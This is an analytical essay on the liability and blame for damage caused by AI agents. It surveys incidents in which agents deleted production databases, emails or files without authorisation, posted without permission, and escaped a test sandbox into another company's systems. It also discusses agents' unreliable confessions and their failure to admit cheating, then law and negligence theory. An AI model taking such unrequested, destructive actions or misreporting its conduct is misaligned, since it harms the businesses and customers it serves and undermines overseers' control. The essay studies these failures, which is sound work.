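| Delay every deletion by 48 hours | Railway | PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion |
| Keep a recent backup with another company | PocketOS | PocketOS could have restored most of its data the same day |

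PocketOS could have moved the key in a few minutes, but only if it had realised the key was dangerous. Railway was better placed to know. It already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, but not those sent by a program. On April 13, eleven days before the accident, a customer deleted the wrong volume with the same command and asked for help on Railway's forum. A Railway employee replied in the thread (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*) that the deletion was permanent and that the command bypassed the safeguard.

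That customer's mistake also lends some support to Amazon's argument that people can do the same damage as agents. The comparison is inexact because the customer meant to delete a volume and picked the wrong one, while nobody had asked the PocketOS agent to delete anything.

The car-rental firms and the people renting from them suffered most of the harm. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the database but were still paying their bills. The rental firms had not chosen the agent, the key or the host, and Crane writes that they had "no idea any of it was possible".

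Railway had recovered the data by April 27, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), so the permanent loss was much smaller than Crane first feared. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Crane could not have known this when he wrote his post, because after 30 hours Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

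Railway changed its system within about a week. *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1, announced that deletions ordered by a program would also wait 48 hours, and named the accident as the reason. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make the scope of each key clearer. Abdelwahab writes that the problem "can't happen moving forward", but that is true only of this command. In a later forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had erased data with a command inside the database and asked for the same kind of recovery. The customer was told that Railway's safeguard covered the deletion of a volume, which was a very different case. An agent with the database password could still cause that kind of loss.

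Crane blamed Cursor for advertising protections that failed, but he blamed Railway more because its design put every customer at risk. He left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later essay. He stressed that PocketOS had paid for the best model on the market, so nobody could blame its choice of a cheaper one. His summary lists "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure" but no failure by PocketOS. He had already contacted lawyers, which would give anyone a reason not to admit fault.

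Many users on X argued that PocketOS was as much to blame as its suppliers, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway accepted some of the blame for its confusing keys and lack of a delay, but it also used the occasion to recommend its own tools for agents. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time Railway restored the data.

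Another developer judged himself much more harshly after a similar loss. Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code when a setup mistake on a new laptop led the agent to destroy the live site, including a database with years of course data. AWS support helped him recover it. In Nolan (2026), *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, he says he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed safety checks by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish. Grigorev had no angry business customers or dispute with his host, so he could more easily be frank. These statements alone don't show that he was more at fault than Crane.

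### Two cases at Meta and a disputed one in Sweden

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how OpenClaw had started deleting her email. She had given it access herself and asked it to suggest what to delete or archive, then wait for her approval. Messages from her phone did not stop it, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. Yue thought the instruction to wait was lost when the software shortened its record of a long session, and she called the episode a rookie mistake. The agent only needed to read her email to make suggestions, so read-only access would have prevented the deletions without making it less useful.

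The Information reported another accident at Meta in March. An engineer asked an agent to analyse a colleague's question on an internal forum, and the agent posted an answer without the engineer's permission. The colleague followed the advice, which was wrong, and for about two hours employees could see company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data. If the agent had been unable to post, it would have had to give its answer to the engineer, who might have spotted the mistake or passed it on. As in Amazon's shopping business, a person took the harmful step, so limiting the agent's access would have offered only partial protection.

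The third case may not have involved an agent. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, summarises the claim that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. The broadcaster, TV4, postponed the premiere from November 22 to 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* brought the story to a wider audience.

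Anonymous sources told a newspaper that AI had deleted a season of a Swedish reality series, but the broadcaster, TV4, denied it and blamed human error and a failed backup, according to *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season Weeks Before It* (Prada, 2026). *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) also reports the denial. The matter is not quite as settled as that headline suggests, because neither TV4 nor the newspaper's sources have published server records. Still, TV4 issued its denial under its own name and gave an explanation that is hardly flattering to itself. Until better evidence appears, the incident should not count as an accident caused by an agent.

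### How typical these accidents are

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* covers 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker, which suggests that these five incidents were not isolated. Cyera sells products that protect companies from this sort of damage, so it benefits from a long list, but even if half the cases were doubtful, the PocketOS accident would still be one of many.

The accident rate can't be calculated from the number of cases, because nobody counts the deployments in which nothing went wrong. If each of the 188 accidents happened at a different firm, they would have affected nearly 2% of 10,000 firms using agents, but about 0.02% of a million.

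For the same reason, a collection of accidents cannot show by itself how much broad access adds to the risk. Suppose that 80% of the agents in the collection had broad access. If 80% of all agents have broad access, then agents with it cause accidents at the same rate as those without it. If only 40% of all agents have it, they cause accidents at six times the rate of the others. The surveys and usage records give only a rough idea of how common broad access is, so this calculation is not yet possible with real figures.

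A well-documented case is better evidence that a particular accident was avoidable than that such accidents are common. For example, the agent at PocketOS could not have deleted the database without the key, regardless of how many other firms use Cursor.

The public cases are also unrepresentative. They probably include too many deletions and too few leaks, because a deleted database stops a business immediately, while a leak of customer records may go unnoticed for months. The Kiro outage became news because employees spoke to a newspaper, and the PocketOS case did because its founder wrote a vivid post. Most firms have no reason to publicise their own mistakes, so the true number of accidents is larger than any list shows. This does not mean the rate is high, since the number of uneventful deployments is also unknown and must be far larger.

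Collections based on news reports can also repeat the reports' mistakes. The OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, with an AI-written summary. The entry reports significant data loss without mentioning that Railway recovered the data, and it classifies PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, under real estate. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reproduces a news story that dates the accident to "Friday, April 25", which was a Saturday. These errors are small, but a researcher who used such entries to count accidents by industry or by lasting damage would get some of the counts wrong.

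Chandler reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. That is more than three times Cyera's total, but the two numbers can't be added together or meaningfully compared because they rest on different definitions. An unrequested action may do no harm, and an agent can do harm while following its instructions exactly.

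Some serious accidents involve no buyer. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes several from that summer that happened while labs were testing their own models, so no customer had set the permissions. In one, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A collection that mixes such cases with accidents like PocketOS's would be a poor guide to how often buyers are at fault.

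### What agents write about their own mistakes

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database, it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had "violated every principle" it had been given. Crane treats this confession as testimony, "the agent on the record, in writing", and much of the coverage featured it. Other agents have produced similar statements. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit wiped a database during a freeze on changes and then wrote that it had panicked, according to Fortune (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire* reports that in November 2026 an agent assigned to renumber pages deleted a law professor's lecture notes and blamed its "own carelessness".

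These statements are weak evidence of why an agent acted. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the current conversation, and that agents tend to say what will please the user. An angry owner who asks for an explanation is likely to get an apology. A new copy of the same model, shown the same record of commands, would probably write much the same confession even though it had deleted nothing. Models can also fail to admit what they did, as with those that did not admit to cheating in the British government's tests.

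Parts of a confession can still be useful if someone checks them. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the test copy. Nobody can confirm what it assumed, but the text it produced before sending the command might show whether it had considered the live system. Railway's records can show which key the agent used and what that key allowed. The confession lists only the agent's failings and does not mention the key, so a reader who relied on it would not learn that PocketOS had stored the key in a file, or that Railway had allowed the key to be used to delete a live database.

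## What the law says about who answers for an agent

Someone harmed by an AI agent mostly has to rely on rules that existed before agents did. They can sue a firm for breach of contract if it broke a promise to them, or for negligence if it failed to take reasonable care. Product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. Newer laws on AI add to these rules in places. But a buyer whose agent loses customers' money will usually be the first to pay, and it may struggle to recover the loss from its suppliers.

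### Blaming the software

The best-known ruling concerns a chatbot rather than an agent. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. A linked page on the site gave the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the discount.

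In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers need not check one page of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 for the difference in fares.

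The reasoning applies easily to agents, since a shop's agent that issues a refund acts for the shop at least as clearly as a chatbot speaks for an airline. But the decision is weak authority. Small-claims rulings don't bind other courts, and the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, giving no information about the chatbot and relying on contract terms it didn't produce. Rivers therefore never had to decide what precautions would have been enough, or whether the chatbot's supplier should share the cost.

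California has ruled out a similar defence by statute. *California AB 316* (2025) bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in court that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This covers labs, agent makers and buyers. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

This doesn't make any of them automatically liable. The person suing still has to prove a claim, and the defendant can still dispute the cause, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. A company in Amazon's position after the Kiro outage could still blame an engineer's misconfigured access, but not the agent's decision to delete the environment. Defendants will probably rely more on foreseeability, arguing that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. That is harder to argue when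 the agent had far too much access, because there have been official warnings about the danger of broad access.

### What the AI Act requires of buyers

The main duties that the European Union's AI Act places on buyers, which it calls deployers, apply when they use "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or rights even when used as instructed, they must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

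Article 26 does not explicitly require least privilege. The provider's instructions could create a duty to restrict access, so if a lab tells customers to keep an agent away from live databases, that advice may bind them. A trained overseer may still miss the one action that matters, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did.

These duties have not started. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of these uses. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that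 the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

The regulation also exempts most high-risk systems already in use on the start date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer that installs an agent in autumn 2027 to screen job applicants could therefore avoid the duties for a while, although few agents go long without a major change.

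A shop's refund agent doesn't match any of the listed examples, so Article 26 would probably never apply to it, however much money it could move. Article 26 might apply if the agent also decided which customers could buy on credit. The shop already has a milder duty. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that deployers must take measures to support the "AI literacy" of staff who work with these systems. The shop could comply by teaching its clerk how agents fail, without changing what its agent can access.

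### When the software maker pays

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives injured customers a right to compensation in some cases, which the AI Act's duties on deployers do not. It replaces product liability rules from 1985 and expressly counts software as a product. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that go on the market or into service from that date.

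Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that older products stay under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. Many agents run online and their makers change them every few weeks, so an agent from 2025 could come under the new rules. Unless safety rules set a different threshold, a change counts as substantial only if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. Whether a better model or a new default setting meets that test is open to dispute.

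A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, including when someone uses it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to hand over evidence. The court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that a defect is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules could help people harmed by an agent, because they rarely have its logs.

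The manufacturer also can't use a contract to escape liability to the victim, and a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. Suppose a photo-printing shop gives a defective agent far too much access, and the agent deletes a customer's family pictures. The agent's maker could owe the customer full compensation despite the shop's carelessness, and would have to seek a contribution from the shop under national law.

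But the directive covers few of the losses that office agents are likely to cause. Only individuals can claim for their own losses, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. PocketOS's database would not have qualified, because it was business data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that the directive also excludes purely financial losses. A customer whose account balance the agent had emptied therefore could not claim, although the photo shop's customer could claim for the pictures.

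A buyer can also become a manufacturer under the directive if it develops a product for its own use, puts its own name on someone else's product, or substantially modifies a product and then puts it into service. A shop that builds a refund agent on a lab's model could therefore be the manufacturer, with the lab as the maker of a component. Choosing the settings of an agent it bought is much less likely to make the shop a manufacturer. The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. This exemption may protect volunteers who contribute to a program like OpenClaw, but it would not protect a company that sells an agent built on the program.

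The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October 2026 for a new liability law. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants it to cover testing and development as well. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the changes to the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. That reply offers little to someone who has lost money to an agent, because the Act's duties on deployers have not begun and do not include paying that person back.

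In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, spoke to Jahangir (2026) about another difficulty, which is how to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to one AI system. The Socialists and Greens propose making labs answer for defective models, but that alone would not settle how much a buyer should pay for giving too much access to a model that works normally.

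### Official guidance on access

Governments have been more specific about agents' access in guidance than in law. Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on January 22, 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), the framework's main defence against harmful actions is to limit an agent's tools, permissions and working environment. Under the framework, firms should also assign clear responsibilities to people. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* adds that the framework calls for least privilege and for each agent to have its own identity, tied to a supervising agent or user. For the shop, this would mean giving the refund agent a separate account and naming an employee who answers for it.

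Singapore's framework for agentic AI does not bind buyers. The ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents it as guidance and recommendations, and the law firm CMS calls it a best-practice guide.

The guidance against broad access that the Australian Signals Directorate issued with its foreign partners isn't binding either. The American agency CISA (2026) announced it on May 1, warning of "accountability gaps", and the National Security Agency called it an information sheet, according to TechInformed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also suggests that firms consider reducing or dropping low-value processes instead of giving them to an agent. A shop that refunds thousands of shoes in the wrong size, for example, might do better to correct its size chart than to have an agent handle the refunds.

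Guidance can still matter in a negligence case, because a court deciding what a careful firm would have done may look at what the authorities recommended. A shop that had given its agent unlimited access to payments after May 2026 would struggle to claim it had not been warned. It could reply that most firms do the same, and cite the survey in which only a third of respondents enforced least privilege, but a court can find a common practice careless.

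Following the guidance is difficult in firms with many agents. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten specialists and surveyed 370 executives for Credo AI, an AI governance company. They found that agents usually run with the access of the employee who created them. One interviewee in healthcare explained that a colleague cleared to see patients' records could build an agent and share it with someone without clearance, giving that person access to the records. Interviewees also doubted that firms could keep a person in charge of every agent. Of the executives, 80.2% rated automatic blocks on agents that break company policy as critical or highly critical. Credo AI benefits from such worries, but the healthcare example describes an ordinary way to break an access rule unintentionally.

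### Contracts and insurance

A buyer and its suppliers settle much of their liability to each other by contract. Business software suppliers commonly disclaim responsibility for how buyers use a product and cap what they will pay if it fails, often at the fees for a set period. A contract may also include an indemnity, which requires the buyer to reimburse the supplier if an outsider sues the supplier over the buyer's use. These clauses bind only the parties that agreed to them, so they can't stop the shop's customers from suing.

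On October 13, 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting financial losses, ActuIA reports. A firm whose agent uses the bank's website through computer use could therefore lose money through the agent's mistake and find that the bank refuses to refund it. The warning doesn't override the law, so a court could still decide otherwise in a particular case. The terms of labs and agent makers may also differ from the bank's position.

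Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, defends putting the burden on customers on theoretical grounds. He argues that whoever accepts a service is responsible because they could have refused it. In his account, the model proposes an action, the agent software accepts it, and the payment system allows the request. The agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent, and terms and conditions pass the risk of using outside tools to the user, except for serious bugs.

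Burgess describes causes and choices, not how courts have ruled. His principle works well for a shop that knowingly gives an agent access to every account, but badly for PocketOS, which accepted a key without knowing what the key could delete. Burgess concedes that people often agree to terms with little thought and long before anything goes wrong.

Insurance may pay for some losses that a buyer can't recover, depending on the policy's wording. A policy that covers injuries and property damage may not cover money sent to the wrong person, and an insurer can exclude all losses caused by AI. A buyer would need to check both points before relying on a policy to justify giving an agent broad access.

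### If the refund agent pays out other customers' money

Suppose the shop lets customers keep refunds as store credit. Its agent needs access only to the balance of the customer it is helping, but the shop has given it an account that can pay money out of any balance. Over one weekend, the agent mixes up customers with similar names and takes $60 from each of 300 balances. It sends the total, $18,000, to the bank accounts of other customers, none of whom intended fraud.

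| Who could sue whom | Likely basis | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The 300 customers could sue the shop | The shop owes them their balances | Each has lost only $60, so few would bother to go to court |
| The shop could sue the people it paid | They received the money by mistake | Some may have spent it in good faith |
| The shop could sue the agent's maker | Breach of contract or negligence | The shop chose the access, and the contract may cap the claim |
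| The 300 customers could sue the agent's maker or the lab | Negligence | They have no contract with either, and many courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss |

The customers' claim against the shop is by far the strongest. They don't need to show that anyone was careless or explain how the agent works, because the shop still owes them the credit. In California, AB 316 would stop the shop from blaming the agent, and a court elsewhere might well reject that excuse, as Rivers did. The EU's product liability directive would not help the customers against the agent's maker, since they have lost only money. They might have a separate claim under data protection law, which the directive leaves untouched, if the agent had also revealed their personal details.

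A sensible shop would restore the balances at once and then try to limit its own loss. If it got $10,000 back from the people it had paid, it would still be short $8,000. If its contract capped the agent maker's liability at a year's fees, or $6,000, the shop would lose at least $2,000 even if the maker were entirely at fault. If a court put half the blame on the shop for granting such wide access, the shop would probably recover no more than $4,000.

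How a court would divide the blame is uncertain. The shop would have a stronger case if the product had offered no narrower access, or if a setting had not worked as labeled, as Michael and Roesner found with one of Claude's approval settings. Its case would be weaker if it had ignored the maker's instructions to limit each session to one customer.

*Moffatt* and AB 316 leave open what counts as reasonable care when a firm sets an agent's permissions. A court might treat least privilege as the standard, or it might accept that a small shop could reasonably rely on the product's defaults. European courts will have to decide whether an agent is defective if it lets a buyer grant dangerous access without a clear warning. The maker can argue that the buyer chose to grant the access, but the directive also takes reasonably foreseeable use into account, and a maker whose customers routinely grant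 too much access would struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable.

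## Are buyers to blame for accidents that narrower access would have prevented?

A shop whose agent empties its customers' store credit has to restore the money whether or not the shop was careless. But the shop is to blame only if it should have acted differently. Showing that narrower access would have prevented the accident doesn't establish this, because giving the agent no access at all would also have prevented it, and the agent would then have been unable to issue refunds.

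### Three conditions for blame

A buyer is to blame for an accident that narrower access would have prevented if it controlled the agent's access, could have foreseen the kind of harm that followed, and had a reasonable alternative. These conditions adapt a traditional test of moral responsibility. In *Designing Responsibility*, an essay on failures in large organisations, Thompson (2017) holds people responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

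Few buyers have complete control over an agent's access. If a product connects to a whole mailbox or not at all, the buyer cannot choose a narrower connection but can still go without the agent. Thompson similarly argues that officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they had no say in what their options were, and that they are still responsible for the one they picked.

Blaming a buyer requires only that they could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. According to Thompson, an executive need not have foreseen what a particular subordinate would do, as long as the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Deliberate or careless ignorance is no excuse. A shop owner could hardly predict that an agent would confuse two customers called Maria Lopez on a Saturday night, but an owner who lets the agent pay out of every balance should expect it to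 pay out of the wrong one occasionally. What a buyer should have known also depends on the date. A firm that gave an agent unrestricted access in 2024 had much less warning than one that did so after the joint official guidance of May 2026.

Ordinary people also seem to judge fault by who had the duty and ability to prevent the harm. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI, including one in which an AI system deleted business data. Participants said whether each party had helped cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to prevent it, and then divided the fault. When two parties had both contributed by accident, the one with more of the duty and ability received at least as large a share in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the same shares had been assigned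 at random. Participants may have tried to be consistent with their earlier answers about duty and ability, so their reasoning is probably less consistent than the results suggest.

### What narrower access is worth

Whether an alternative was reasonable depends largely on how much of a burden it would have been. The best-known way to weigh that burden comes from a case about a barge, the *Anna C*. In January 1944, it and five other barges broke loose from a pier in New York harbour after workers from a tug had adjusted the ropes. The *Anna C* drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and nobody was aboard to notice the leak, so it sank with its cargo of flour.

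Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault. He reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the seriousness of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the probability multiplied by the loss:

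B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He accepted that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison", so he counted the attendant's freedom as part of the burden. But the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, and the owner should have expected other people to work hastily and make mistakes. Hand concluded the attendant should have been aboard during working hours.

For an AI agent, B is the cost of narrowing its access, including the value of any work it can no longer do. L is the harm an accident does to everyone, and P is how much broad access raises the chance of an accident, since some risk remains even with narrow access. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that Hand's test differs somewhat from the one economists now use in his name. The version here is closer to the economists' because it compares the cost of one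 extra precaution with the harm it would prevent.

The figures in the following example are illustrative and do not come from a real firm.

| | Everyone, including the buyer | The buyer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of narrowing access | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Chance of an accident that broad access adds each year | 2% | 2% |
| Loss if the accident happens | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected yearly harm from broad access | $8,000 | $2,000 |
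| Cheaper choice | Narrow the access | Leave it broad |

The buyer should narrow the access, because doing so costs $5,000 a year and prevents an expected loss of $8,000. But only $2,000 of that loss would fall on the buyer. If it considers only its own money, it will leave the access broad and come out $3,000 ahead, while other people bear an expected loss of $6,000.

A buyer can make this choice with perfect information. With these costs, narrowing the access is worthwhile for everyone combined once the added risk exceeds 1.25% a year, but for the buyer alone only above 5%. Between those figures, advice about protecting its own business gives a selfish buyer no reason to change. At a 2% risk, such a buyer would narrow the access only if it expected to bear more than $250,000 of the $400,000 loss.

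The test can also favour broad access. If the narrower account stopped the agent from doing $4,000 worth of useful work, narrowing would cost $9,000 in all, more than the $8,000 of expected harm. Leaving the access broad would then be a defensible decision, even if the accident happened.

Another precaution may also be better value than narrower access. Suppose that a $500 backup would cut the loss from $400,000 to $50,000. It would reduce expected harm by $7,000 a year, leaving only $1,000 a year, too little to justify spending $5,000 on narrower access. Similarly, an attendant could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, but he could have called the tugs before the *Anna C* sank. A buyer who grants broad access but keeps a tested backup may therefore deserve no blame, while one who neither narrows access nor keeps a tested backup does deserve blame.

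The test's main practical weakness is that nobody knows P, the probability of an accident. *Operational Agency* (2026), an article that applies Hand's formula to AI, counts the cost of filters, limits and human oversight as the burden, and proposes using an AI system's own risk assessments to estimate P and the loss. If an agent recorded a high risk of deleting live data just before it did so, that record would be useful evidence, but it would cover only one command. A buyer sets permissions months in advance and needs an estimate for the whole year.

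Buyers often don't need a good estimate of the risk. If moving a key out of an agent's reach costs $50 of an employee's time and the key could cause a $400,000 loss, the precaution is worth taking if it prevents more than one accident per 8,000 years of use. Few buyers could be confident that their risk was lower than that. This comparison is much less helpful when narrowing access would take months of engineering, and a firm that guesses wrong then has a better excuse.

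### Whether a supplier should have prevented it

A lab or cloud host can often prevent an accident more cheaply than its customers can. Suppose a host's 1,000 customers could each narrow their agents' access for $5,000 a year, or $5 million in all, and the host could protect them equally well by delaying every deletion for two days, at a cost of $200,000. Expecting all the customers to act would be wasteful. Legal scholars call the party that can avoid an accident at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider", a term from the work of Guido Calabresi.

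Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, would place the loss on whichever party was best placed to calculate whether a precaution was worthwhile and act on the answer, instead of having a court do the calculation. This approach suits AI agents well in one respect, since a host knows far more than a court about how often customers delete things by mistake.

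Who is best able to prevent an accident depends on the precaution. Railway knew that a program could delete a volume without delay, and could have changed that for all its customers. But it could not know which files PocketOS's agent needed to read, just as an AI lab cannot tell which of a shop's 40,000 customer records matter to today's refund. The easiest arrangement is often for the host to make dangerous actions slow or reversible and for the buyer to decide which accounts the agent can use.

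A buyer also has to plan around what its suppliers actually do. If it knows that its host deletes data immediately, it can't reasonably act as though there were a delay, even if the host should have added one. Once the host does add one, the risk falls, and the buyer may no longer need its own precaution. The objection is therefore a good reason to blame the supplier as well, but it fully excuses the buyer only if the buyer could reasonably assume that the supplier had acted.

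*Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes dividing liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to repair it. Considering resources makes sense when deciding who should compensate the victims, but they have little to do with blame, since a shop with little money can be as careless as a multinational.

Defaults and marketing give buyers a different excuse. Shapira and colleagues explain that when OpenClaw is installed on a personal computer, it can by default reach all the files, passwords and services on it. On a separate machine, the user can give it access only to selected services and limit what it does there, for example by letting it read a calendar but not change it. Someone who accepts the default has made less of a choice than someone who removes a limit, and may not realise there was anything to decide.

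How far buyers can be excused depends on their expertise. A hairdresser who installs an agent to handle bookings can reasonably assume that the maker chose sensible defaults, but a bank with a security department can't, because it employs people to check them. Misleading claims about what a setting does should shift blame to the maker, since the buyer could not have foreseen the harm. General promises that an agent is safe or reliable are a weaker excuse. If a firm would not give a new clerk the payroll password, an advertisement praising an agent's judgement is not an obvious reason to give it to the agent.

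### Acts that nobody could predict

Nobody at PocketOS expected the agent to look for a key in an unrelated file and use it to delete the database. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that with some machines, this kind of surprise leaves nobody responsible. People can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they control it, and control requires knowing how it will behave. The operator of an ordinary machine learns this from the manual. If a candle burns down the house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.

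In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns from an office building's traffic one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the building's managers did not tell the lift to do it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

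Most AI agents do not retrain themselves as they work, but the argument also applies to them because they choose their own steps. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) accept that people will sometimes have a legitimate excuse for harm caused through AI. They call this a culpability gap and distinguish it from three other gaps, which concern people's ability to explain their decisions, the public's ability to scrutinise officials, and designers' and users' willingness to prevent harm.

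But they deny that unpredictability always excuses the people in charge. A military commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission can be culpable for that decision if the weapon unlawfully kills civilians. The same is true of a car company manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can adequately predict what it will do. Neither needs to have predicted the particular death, because the blame is for the earlier decision to use the system.

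This reply is even stronger for permissions. A buyer can't list everything an agent will try, but it can usually find out what the agent's account allows. The less predictable the agent is, the more reason the buyer has to restrict the account. Even Matthias's lift could have had a fixed rule that sent a car to anyone who had waited five minutes, whatever the software had learned about traffic. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers, although he treats this as a separate point.

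Some accidents would still be nobody's fault. Suppose a shop gave its agent only a refund tool with a $50 cap, and the agent got past the cap through an undiscovered flaw in the payment system. The shop would have taken a sensible precaution against the mistakes it could foresee.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and divides it into two narrower ones, concerning knowledge and control. PocketOS mainly lacked knowledge of what its key could do. At Amazon, according to the Financial Times' sources, engineers knew they were letting the agent work without intervention, so they had chosen to give up control, which is much harder to excuse than PocketOS's lack of knowledge.

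People may blame buyers less than this reasoning suggests. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told 50 people about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and the user's at 45. In a second experiment, when the user had explicitly ordered the hacking, the user's blame rose to 87 and the AI's fell to 47. Adding the AI's developer to the story made participants see the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause.

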